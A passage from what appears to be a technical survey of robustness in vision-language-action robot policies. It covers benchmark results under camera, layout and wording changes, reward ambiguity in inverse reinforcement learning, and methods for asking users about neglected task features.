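- *Image noise*: they add blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass.
- *Object layout*: they add distracting objects or move the target.
- *Wording*: they rewrite the instruction, for example by calling a plate a flat surface used for holding food.
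- *Lighting*: they vary the colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
- *Background*: they replace the textures of walls, floor and table.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the most damaging changes first. The averages are simple means over the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested. Five of the ten are OpenVLA or derived from it, so the averages partly reflect that family's weaknesses. The figures for π0.5 come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which quotes another group's results on the same benchmark.

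| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 96.9 |
| Camera viewpoint | 26.1 | 0.8 | 56.4 | 13.8 | 65.1 | 72.0 |
| Robot's starting pose | 26.6 | 3.5 | 31.9 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 76.6 |
| Image noise | 49.1 | 15.2 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 86.7 |
| Object layout | 58.5 | 28.5 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 86.0 |
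| Wording | 62.8 | 23.0 | 79.5 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| Lighting | 67.1 | 8.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 96.1 |
| Background | 71.6 | 34.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 95.2 |

The newer π0.5 is much more robust than the other models, but the camera and the starting pose are still its two largest weaknesses.

Some of the differences between models come from their cameras. OpenVLA receives only the external view, while OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist, which this benchmark does not move. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera, and its success rate under new viewpoints was 10.4%, compared with 56.4% for the version with it. When they blacked out the external view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of trials. With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero, so these policies do depend on camera input,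 even if they use it poorly.

The layout category combines two changes, adding distracting objects and moving the target. Adding objects had little effect on five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it looks like. This is consistent with the robot grasping the soup instead of the salad dressing.

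Real scenes usually differ from training in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per combination, and compared the results with a baseline that assumes each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. For example, if a policy succeeds in 90% of unaltered scenes and in 60% under each change alone, the baseline for both together is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 40%. The measured success rates were consistently below the baselines. Tests of one change at a time therefore underestimate how much the success rate drops in a new kitchen where both the camera position and the lighting are different.

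### Which kinds of change do the most damage

A ranking like the one in the table depends on how large the researchers make each change, and there is no common scale for comparing a 30-degree camera shift with a new tablecloth. The same model can get different results from two versions of the same kind of change. When Li and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO with another set of camera viewpoints, it succeeded in 48.5% of trials, compared with 72.0% in the table. Under their viewpoints, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90.0% of LIBERO-Spatial trials but only 13.7% of LIBERO-Long trials.

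Two benchmarks with other tasks help check the ranking. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has 28 tasks for one or two robot arms in a different simulator and tests 19 kinds of change. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT and π0.5 on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task and ran 200 episodes for each pair of task and change. Success rates were low even without any change. ACT averaged 29.2% on the one-armed tasks and 44.5% on the two-armed tasks, and π0.5 averaged 21.2% and 12.6%. To reduce noise, Morgan and colleagues averaged the effects only over tasks where the success rate without any change was at least 10%.

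Changes to the scene's appearance or the camera reduced ACT's success by about 29% with either one arm or two, but reduced π0.5's by only 8% with one arm and 10% with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the gap, because π0.5 has a large image encoder pretrained on web data, while ACT was trained from scratch with a much smaller one. The two models differ in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis. Randomizing the objects' starting positions lowered π0.5's success more, by 12.9% with one arm and 51.4% with two. ACT's success fell by 21.8% and 40.9%. Changing an object's size did little harm and sometimes helped, since a larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up.

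Wang, Zhang and colleagues present the other benchmark in *LIBERO-X*. They recorded 2,520 new demonstrations in 100 scenes and trained five models on them. Their test has five levels, and each level after the first keeps the previous level's changes and adds another.

| Level | Added change | Average success of five models | Success of π0.5 | Share of the previous level's successes lost, on average |
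|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object positions | 39.4% | 65.2% | |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6% | 53.2% | 25% |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 17.0% | 36.0% | 43% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and object types | 11.5% | 24.1% | 32% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2% | 18.0% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues describe the 3.3-point drop at level 5 as modest. However, few successes remained by then, and rewording removed 28% of them, a slightly larger share than the larger shifts removed at level 2. Rearranging the objects reduced success the most by both measures. The success rate at level 1 is low partly because Wang and colleagues stop each trial after 1.1 times the average human time, and looser limits raised the success rates.

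At level 4, success rates across the models ranged from 7.5% to 28.9% with familiar targets and similar-looking distractors, and from 0.8% to 7.2% with objects the models had not seen in training. For a robot trained on ceramic mugs, the glass mug is closer to the harder case.

In most of these studies, changes to geometry, such as the camera position, the arm's starting pose or the target's location, reduce success more than changes to colour, light or background. This is true of the average model and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, all three models on LIBERO-PRO, and π0.5 on Colosseum V2. The exceptions are mostly models with weaker vision. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA did almost as badly under new lighting as under a new starting pose. WorldVLA, which like OpenVLA uses only the external camera, succeeded in 17.1% of trials with new backgrounds and 27.9% with new starting poses.

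Which geometric change hurts most depends on the model. Camera changes hurt UniVLA far more than new starting poses did (1.8% success against 46.2%), while the reverse was true for π0-FAST (65.1% against 21.6%).

Where wording ranks also varies between models. The OTTER policy uses the instruction to select which parts of the image to process. In Tsagkas and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Plus, the better of its two versions lost 57 percentage points under reworded instructions, twice as much as under new camera viewpoints. Interpreting such a loss requires knowing whether the instruction affects the policy's actions at all.

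### What an ignored instruction shows

A policy can pass a rewording test because it interprets both wordings correctly or because it ignores the instruction entirely. The table shows what three idealised policies would do in a familiar scene when the instruction changes.

| Policy | Reworded instruction | No instruction | Instruction naming another object in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the image | Usual task | Usual task | Usual task |
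| Uses the meaning of the words | Usual task | Depends on its default | Task with the other object |
| Uses only the exact wording | May fail | May fail | Other object, if the sentence is familiar |

Fei and colleagues ran all three tests. Rewording the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only a little. Removing the instruction left success about the same on LIBERO-Object, and success fell substantially only on LIBERO-Long. The researchers then named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success criterion to match. Success dropped to nearly zero, and in most of the runs they inspected, the robot carried out the original task, such as picking up the soup when told to pick up the butter. For these scenes, OpenVLA-OFT behaves like the policy in the first row.

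In the introduction to *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues write that the models are severely sensitive to small rewordings, but in the results they describe the models as apparently stable under rewording and attribute the stability to overfitting. The example with the random letters supports the second description, at least for that task.

The ACT policies in Colosseum V2 are an even clearer case of policies ignoring their instructions. Their success rates changed by less than 1% when the researchers reworded the instruction, and hardly at all when they removed it, took it from another task or replaced it with random English words. One network still succeeded 44.5% of the time across twelve two-armed tasks, so the scene must have been enough to identify the task. This matches the argument in *APT* that ignoring an instruction the image already implies barely hurts a policy in training.

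A network that ignores instructions may therefore still be able to learn to follow them. But if a user asks for the tomato sauce, the robot still pursues the demonstrators' goal, because the instruction has no effect on its actions.

π0.5 does react to words, although not always in a useful way. On the two-armed tasks of Colosseum V2, its success rate fell by 63.6% with reworded instructions, 72.2% with none, 87.8% with an instruction from another task and 91.2% with random words. The loss under another task's instruction is not clearly a failure, because a robot that obeys the new instruction will not complete the old task. The loss under rewording is a failure, since the user wants the same thing as before.

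Elsewhere in the paper, Morgan and colleagues report this loss from rewording as 24.0%. Both figures can be correct if 24.0 is the loss in percentage points and 63.6% is the same loss as a share of the unaltered success rate. The unaltered rate would then be about 38%, which is plausible because the average leaves out the tasks that π0.5 rarely completes.

A policy can also use part of an instruction and ignore the rest. Tsagkas and colleagues showed this on a real SO-101 robot arm with four pairs of skills and objects. For one pair, they trained the policy on 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then tested the untrained combinations, such as an instruction to rotate the banana. They gave each run one point for the right object, one for the right motion and one for completing the task.

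π0.5 earned 95.8% of the points on the trained combinations and 38.2% on the swapped ones. OTTER earned 93.8% and 30.6%. The swapped scores are close to the 33.3% that a robot would earn by always choosing the right object but getting nothing else right. In most of the swapped runs, the robot went to the banana and moved it back. It used the instruction to choose the object, but its motion depended on the object rather than the instruction.

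Tsagkas and colleagues propose a model, w²VLA, that receives the object's location and the name of the skill through separate parts of the network. It scored 91.7% on the swapped combinations. Rewording the instructions did not lower its score on LIBERO-Plus, but this is not evidence that the policy can handle varied language, because a separate planning model translates each reworded instruction into the same short command before the policy receives it.

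### One demonstration from the new viewpoint

Large losses under a new camera position might suggest that the robot lacks a skill. Li and colleagues argue that most of the skill is still there, but the image encoder now passes distorted information to the rest of the network. They tested this by freezing π0.5 and adding a very small correction to the output of its image encoder. If $F$ is a list of 2,048 feature values for one patch of the image, the corrected features are

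$$\hat F = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Training adjusts only the scales $\gamma$ and the shifts $\beta$, which are the same for every patch and every image. The correction has 4,096 numbers in total, while the network has more than three billion.

Li and colleagues fitted these numbers to one demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint. The average success rate across the four LIBERO suites rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment, of 4.7 million parameters inside the image encoder, raised it to 90.8%. Adjusting 467 million parameters across the whole model with the same data reached 90.3%, so changing the parts that produce the motions did not improve the result. With the 4.7-million-parameter adjustment, success fell only from 94.6% for small camera shifts to 87.9% for large ones.

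The 4,096 numbers are probably too few to store new motions for 40 tasks, so the result is good evidence that the motions were already in the network. The result also fits a weakness of w²VLA, which lost 79 points under new camera viewpoints on LIBERO-Plus. That model learns to map the object's place in the image to an arm movement, and the mapping is correct only for the training camera. A demonstration from the new camera position provides the missing information.

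The result does not show that the recovered skill is general. Apart from the camera, the test scenes were the standard LIBERO scenes, where object positions are nearly repeated, so a policy that reaches for a memorized location would also recover. Li and colleagues' simulated benchmark varies the camera, lighting, textures and noise, but it does not include moved objects or new starting poses, which require different motions. The unadapted π0.5 already succeeded in 93.5% to 96.2% of trials with changed lighting, textures or noise, so there was little to repair in those conditions.

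Their theoretical argument also covers only changes of appearance and viewpoint. They assume that the best action stays the same and that a simple correction can map the new features close to the old ones. Moving a mug changes the best action, which violates the first assumption. On a real Franka arm, they adapted π0.5 to a new viewpoint with one demonstration for each of five tasks and report consistent success, without giving success rates.

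### How well simulation predicts hardware

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, so their usefulness depends on whether real robots respond to the changes in the same way. Morgan and colleagues checked this for part of Colosseum V2. They rebuilt five of the one-armed tasks with real objects, trained one ACT policy on 60 real demonstrations per task, and ran 20 trials for each of 35 combinations of task and condition.

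Simulation explained about half of the variation in the real success rates ($R^2 = 0.49$). The best-fitting line was

$$\text{simulated rate} = 0.86 \times \text{real rate} + 15.1$$

with both rates in per cent. A combination with 40% success on hardware would typically have about 49.5% in simulation. The match was better for relative effects. When Morgan and colleagues divided each rate by the rate without any change, the simulated and real values differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Some of this disagreement is chance, because a success rate near 50% from 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 points.

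The check supports using simulation to estimate roughly how much of its success a policy loses under a change, but not to predict its success rate on a real robot. It covered only one policy and a narrow set of changes: the object's size and colour, the colour of the background, table and light, and a missing instruction. In the real-robot tests, Morgan and colleagues did not move the camera or randomise the objects' positions, although changes of this kind lowered success the most in simulation.

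## Why demonstrations leave the user's goal open

Every benchmark discussed so far has a test of success written by its designers. A household robot has no such test, only recordings of demonstrators. An engineer could try to infer the reward function behind the recordings, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, but even unlimited recordings of a flawless demonstrator fit many reward functions.

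This ambiguity also affects cloned policies, although they never compute a reward. If the recordings fit two goals that require different actions in a new scene, a policy trained only on those recordings cannot act correctly for both.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A constant reward always does. If every action in every state earns the same number, all episodes of equal length earn the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrators'. (If an episode ends when the mug arrives, a constant positive reward favours dawdling instead.)

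The opposite extreme from a constant reward is a reward of 1 for the action the expert takes in each state and 0 for any other action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions both rewards. The second fits any expert who always acts the same way in the same state, but it only restates the recordings, so it doesn't specify which action to reward in a state the expert never met.

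*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers an expert who takes every optimal action some of the time. Under a constant reward, every action is optimal, so this expert would sometimes drop the mug on purpose. Recordings without dropped mugs then rule out the constant reward, but only if the expert who made them really acts this way.

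### What the expert's mistakes reveal

An expert who never makes a mistake shows which action is best but not by how much. Cao and colleagues therefore analyse an expert who chooses better actions more often and worse ones less often, with a known degree of randomness $\lambda$. They assume that the observer knows this expert's exact probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action in each state. Even so, for any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

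$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $v(s)$ turns out to be the expert's expected future total from state $s$. The behaviour does not reveal $v$.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 unknown numbers. The policy's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free, one per state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same count for a single expert.

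The free numbers matter when the surroundings change. Suppose a kitchen has spoons in the left drawer and forks in the right, and the demonstrator opens the left drawer 73% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, opening the left drawer must be worth about 1 more than opening the right, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. This advantage could come from the drawer itself, perhaps because it opens more easily, or from the spoons. If it comes entirely from the spoons, they must be worth about 1.11 more than the forks, because the demonstrator gets them one step later and $\gamma = 0.9$.

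| Reward behind the choice | Left drawer opened, spoons on the left | Left drawer opened, spoons on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the left drawer | 73% | 73% |
| 1.11 for the spoons | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 for the left drawer, 0.56 for the spoons | 73% | 50% |

We can tell these rewards apart using recordings made after somebody swaps the contents, but not using recordings from the original kitchen alone. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two experts have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments, or discount the future differently, their behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

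Robot datasets rarely meet the conditions. They pool recordings from many operators, who may have different goals, and the amount of randomness in each operator's choices is unknown.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out how much could be learned about the reward from an unlimited supply of different kinds of data. They describe the remaining uncertainty as the set of changes to the reward that would leave the data the same.

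*Potential shaping* adds a bonus to the reward when the robot reaches a state and subtracts it when the robot leaves. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ changes by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over an endless discounted episode, these changes cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no action can alter. Changing the free numbers in Cao and colleagues' formula changes the reward in this way.

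*Redistribution* applies if the reward depends on an action's outcome. Suppose a robot's throw lands in the bin half the time. A reward of 2 for landing and 0 for missing has the same average as 0 for landing and 2 for missing. Throwing is equally attractive under both rewards, so the choice to throw does not show which outcome the thrower wanted.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
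| Action probabilities of an expert with the assumed randomness, in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Recordings of the same expert | The same, plus rewards for anything the expert cannot reach |
| Recordings of an expert who takes only optimal actions | Any change that keeps those actions optimal where the expert went, with almost no limit on rewards elsewhere |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every initial state, plus rewards for anything unreachable |
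| Noisy comparisons of arbitrary pieces of episodes | Only rewards for impossible events |

The comparisons come from people who watch two robot motions and pick the better one. Noise in their choices helps because the frequency of mistakes shows how close the two motions are in value, whereas error-free choices would show only which motion is better. Estimating the difference in value this way requires that the noise follow the assumed formula exactly and that people judge each pair many times.

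If an expert takes only optimal actions, rewards off its usual path can have any values that don't make leaving the path more attractive than staying on it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this type to continuous states and actions, which robots have. In that setting, rewards can be identified only up to potential shaping and changes in places the expert reaches with probability zero.

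### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome. A factory robot that continues to handle only ceramic and metal mugs can pursue any of the rewards that fit its recordings, because they all lead it to treat those mugs the same way.

Reward functions that agree in every factory scene can disagree about new objects. If the owner's kitchen also has glass, plastic and wooden mugs, a reward function may or may not count each of these as a mug. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible reward functions. All eight are identical in every factory scene, so more factory recordings would not rule any of them out.

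A change in physics can open the same kind of gap even if the objects look familiar. If no grip in the factory ever broke a mug, the reward for a broken mug could be any number without affecting the recordings. That reward matters once the robot handles a more fragile mug. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward depends on the outcome of an action, a reward learned in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever a second environment responds differently to the same action. If the reachable states differ greatly between the two environments, the learned reward in the second depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

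In *The Task Specification Problem*, Agrawal (2022) makes the argument for robotics as a whole, concluding that the main obstacle to a robot butler is how people transfer their knowledge to robots, not learning algorithms or hardware. He presents this as a perspective, and he also co-authored Peng and colleagues' paper. The controlled tests support his conclusion only in part. When a policy fails because somebody moved the bowl, the goal is clear and an expert could show the right motion, so better imitation would solve that case. But better imitation cannot determine which of the eight mug rewards the user wants.

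### Not caring and not attending

Demonstrations can be ambiguous even about objects that appear in all of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy to control the distance.

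Their model describes a motion $\tau$ by a list of features $\phi_i(\tau)$, such as closeness to the table or distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight $\theta_i$, which is how much the person cares about it, and an attention level $\beta_i$, which is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. The probability of demonstrating a motion is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

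Because $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ appear only as a product, demonstrations can reveal only their product. Suppose two routes differ only in their distance from the laptop, with a feature value of 1 for the near route and 4 for the far one.

| Demonstrator | $\theta$ | $\beta$ | Product | Probability of the far route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not care about the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares, but does not attend to it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
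| Cares and attends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |

The first two people produce the same recordings, however many they make. An algorithm that assumes both were paying full attention will infer a weight of zero for each, and the robot will take the near route whenever it is slightly shorter. This will alarm the person who was distracted, though it suits the one who does not care.

### Finding the neglected feature from its variance

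Merker and colleagues use how much each feature varies across demonstrations to decide what to ask about. If five demonstrations pass the laptop at 38, 41, 40, 39 and 42 cm, the variance is 2.5 cm², which suggests that the person was controlling the distance. Distances of 12, 45, 30, 8 and 55 cm have a variance of about 415 cm², which suggests that they were not controlling it.

A variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another, so the method needs a reference. The researchers simulate a demonstrator for every possible subset of the features and record how much each feature varies when demonstrators optimise it and when they ignore it. The algorithm then compares the observed variances with both references and picks the most probable set of neglected features. There are 16 possible sets with four features and 256 with eight. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features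 that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.

High variance in a feature could mean that the person was distracted or that they don't care about it, so the robot gives a fixed message, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. The algorithm then fits one set of weights $\theta$ to all the data. It assumes that the person paid little attention to the laptop in the original demonstrations, and that in the new ones they paid close attention to the laptop and little to everything else. If the distance still varies widely when the person is thinking about it, its fitted weight will be close to zero.

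The method can miss features that matter for state shift. If every mug in the recordings is ceramic, the material has no variance. If the simulated demonstrators handle several materials, the user appears to be controlling the material carefully. If they also handle only ceramic mugs, the lack of variance is uninformative. In both cases, the robot has no reason to ask about glass. The filter can also miss unusual preferences, because it relies on what a typical person would care about. A user who minds the cup passing over the fruit bowl may never be asked about it.

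### What the simulations and the first user study found

In simulation, a seven-joint arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. Four features mattered: the distances from the laptop and the person, the height above the table, and the cup's tilt. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five targeted ones. Merker and colleagues used the learned reward to pick the 20 best motions from a test set and scored them by the true reward. Asking about the detected feature recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features.

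The size of the advantage depended on which feature, or pair of features, the demonstrators neglected. When they neglected height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because motions that were good on the other three features happened to be good on height too. The simulated people also behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the simulation does not test the method on people whose attention works differently.

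For the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand. Each gave three demonstrations per task under three conditions:

- *Unguided*: the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- *Rollout*: the robot first performed the motion that it currently considered best.
- *Explanation*: the robot named the feature that it was uncertain about.

The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and the best test motion. The average change was +0.021 with an explanation, −0.018 without guidance and −0.016 after a rollout. The difference was statistically significant but small on this scale.

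Most of the gain seems to come from how the algorithm weighted the new demonstrations. In the main comparison, only the explanation condition used the attention weights, because the researchers knew which feature people had in mind only in that condition. Without the weights, the change in the explanation condition was −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When the researchers applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation did affect what people did. They mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. After a rollout, they often misidentified the problem.

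People did not find the explanations significantly less work or clearly prefer them. Five chose the explanation as their favourite, five chose the rollout and two chose the unguided version.

The study did not test whether the robot can detect indifference. The researchers told all participants beforehand that all four objectives mattered, so nobody had a weight of zero. The study also did not test the variance method, because the explanation always named the right feature.

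### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

Asking for another demonstration requires the person to show a feature they had trouble showing the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, an October follow-up, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show two motions and ask the person which is better.

In the laptop example, a person who cares about the laptop and is paying attention to it picks the far route 95% of the time, while an indifferent person picks it half the time. The probability of four answers in a row for the far route is about 0.82 for the first person and 0.06 for the second. After seeing those answers, an observer who started with no opinion should consider caring 13 times as likely as indifference. This inference requires the person to pay attention to the laptop while answering, since an inattentive answer looks like an indifferent one, so the robot names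 the feature before it asks.

The follow-up also changes the robot's starting belief about the weights. Standard methods start with the weights implied by the demonstrations, so they may use their first questions to correct a false impression that the laptop is unimportant. Merker and colleagues keep the estimates for features the person controlled well, discard those for neglected features, and set the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot then chooses the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, usually one about a neglected feature.

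In two simulated scenes, the new starting belief scored 13.0% higher on reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gap in any one combination was 30.8%, after four questions.

Naming the feature did not always help in simulation. With one neglected feature, the score rose at first and then fell as the questions continued. If people think only about the laptop, their answers show that the laptop matters, but not how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

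In a second study, also with 12 people, the new starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them helped more. Participants judged simulated motions on a screen, and the researchers again gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. Participants reported much lower physical demand than the people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly (17.4 against 24.2).

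### Two users and one scene

So far, the robot has tried to learn one person's weights. But a robot maker sells the same policy to many people, who may want different things in the same scene. Suppose 70% of owners want the robot to bring the glass mug (action A), and 30% want it to leave that mug and bring a ceramic one (action B). They all say "get my mug", and the policy has no information about which owner is speaking.

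- Always choosing A satisfies 70% of owners.
- Choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.
- Averaging the two actions may satisfy nobody. If the mugs stand 100 cm apart, the gripper closes 30 cm from the glass one.

No policy can satisfy more than 70% under these conditions. If it chooses A with probability $q$, it satisfies a share of $0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is largest at $q = 1$. In the identity that splits a robot's loss into a reward part and an imitation part, the 30-point shortfall is in the reward part, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

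Better imitation can even satisfy fewer owners. If the demonstrators are divided in the same way as the owners, a diffusion policy that copies them faithfully satisfies only 58% of owners. Satisfying more requires deliberately choosing the most common action, which is a decision about the users and not part of behaviour cloning.

The most common action among demonstrators may be the wrong one for the owners. Suppose 70% of demonstrators want action A and the rest want B, but only 40% of owners want A and the rest want B. A robot that always chooses A satisfies 40% of owners, while one that chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% on average. The recordings do not show whether the owners' preferences differ from the demonstrators' in this way.

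The ceiling no longer applies once the policy receives information about the user. If it starts with A and remembers each owner's complaint, it fails the 30% of owners who object only once each, so over ten requests per owner it satisfies 97% of requests. A third action that suits everyone can also remove the ceiling. Bringing both mugs might work, though an owner who is afraid that the robot will break the glass one would still object.

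### What a written instruction adds

Users can resolve this ambiguity by saying what they want, provided the two groups of owners use different words. "Bring the glass mug" and "bring a ceramic mug" are different inputs, so a policy that obeys them can satisfy everyone. The 70% ceiling therefore doesn't apply to instruction-following robots in general, but it does apply to some current policies, which barely responded to the instruction in the controlled tests.

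Following the instruction is not enough if both groups say "get my mug". A vision-language-action model may have learned in pretraining that people often call glass objects mugs, but not what this owner calls them. The owner could add "and the glass one counts", but would first have to realise that the recordings left the question open. Merker and colleagues' message helps with this because it is based on the robot's uncertainty and shows the user which detail to supply.

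Words also tend to name a feature without giving its weight. "Stay away from the laptop" could come from a user who would accept a one-second detour or from one who would accept ten seconds. P11, a participant in the October study, was likewise unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Comparisons of whole motions are better suited to conveying weight, since each motion includes both a distance from the laptop and a detour.

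*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, no reward function that depends only on the current state and action can express the goal, so some instructions cannot be translated into one. For example, a user might want a robot tending two pots to leave at least one uncovered, and consider all three ways of doing this equally good. If the robot's state at the second pot does not include what it did at the first, the three options earn equal reward only if covering each pot earns the same as leaving it open. Covering both pots then earns as much as the acceptable options.

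In this case, a reward can express the goal if the acceptable options need not score equally. A small penalty for each covered pot makes covering both the worst option, although it also ranks the others. Abel and colleagues show that other tasks have no such solution. The user's goal may therefore be clear in words but have no exact counterpart in the $R'$ of the definitions, unless the state also records what the robot has already done.

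### Reward shift and goal misgeneralisation

A robot may also fetch the wrong thing because it learned the wrong goal, even though its demonstrators wanted the same thing as the user. AI safety researchers call a related failure *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue a different goal from the one their designers intended.

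Their best-known example is the game CoinRun, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin in both cases, so $R$ and $R'$ were the same. The training rewards were consistent with both "get the coin" and "reach the end", and the agent's behaviour matched the second.

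When the policy reaches for the lamp instead of the cup, the loss comes from imperfect imitation. There is no reward shift, because the demonstrators and the user both want the cup. In the fruit example, a robot that fetches only apples has copied its demonstrators correctly, but the user wants something else.

The difference affects the remedy. The designers of CoinRun know the goal, so they can train the agent on levels with the coin in other places. The same approach works for the cup and the lamp. But with a reward shift, the people who collected the data cannot make the right new recordings until they learn what the user wants.

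Watching the robot is often not enough to tell state shift from reward shift, since in both cases it moves competently towards the wrong object. An engineer could show the new scene to the original demonstrators and ask what they would do. If they would do what the user wants, the robot misgeneralised. If they would do what the robot did, the user's reward differs from theirs. If they would do something else, both may have happened.

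## Asking the user which changes matter

The original demonstrators can say what they would have done with a glass mug, but a repair has to suit the person who now owns the robot. The repair that takes the least work is *data augmentation*, which needs no new recordings. An engineer alters the mug in every image of the ceramic-mug recordings and leaves the operator's commands unchanged. By doing this, the engineer claims that the altered property should not affect the robot's actions.

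### A recoloured mug with the old action

Let $g$ be an edit that turns a red mug blue. For each recorded pair $(o, a)$, augmentation adds the pair $(g(o), a)$, so the loss is now lowest for a policy that takes the same action in both images. This suits the user if

$$\pi^*_{R'}(g(o)) = \pi^*_{R'}(o)$$

which means that colour is task-irrelevant for this user. The condition will hold for some buyers of the robot and fail for others.

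Suppose all the demonstrations show a red mug. Each scene in the new home contains one mug, which is red a quarter of the time. The trained policy fetches a red mug in 90% of trials and a mug of another colour in 40%, and otherwise stays still. After augmentation with all the colours, it fetches any mug in 90% of trials. One owner wants whichever mug is there. Another wants only the red one, because the rest belong to flatmates, and counts leaving those alone as a success.

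| Owner | Success before augmentation | Success after augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Wants any mug | 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5% | 90% |
| Wants only the red mug | 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 60% = 67.5% | 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% |

The altered images are the same for both owners. More realistic editing would not help the second owner, because the mistake is in the action stored with the images.

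Augmentation also assumes that the recorded action still works after the change. Colour rarely affects a grasp, but shape often does. In VIMA, the simulated tabletop environment that Peng and colleagues use, each action is a whole pick or place described by four numbers, so the recorded action often still works for a new shape. On an arm that receives target joint angles 25 times a second, a grasp recorded with one mug may miss a narrower one.

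Engineers have to choose which changes matter because they cannot simply vary everything in the training data. With VIMA's 29 shapes and 81 colours, a single object has 2,349 possible appearances, and a pair of objects has about 5.5 million. Even if engineers could generate all of these combinations, a policy trained on them would ignore properties that some users care about.

### One failure, one demonstration and one question

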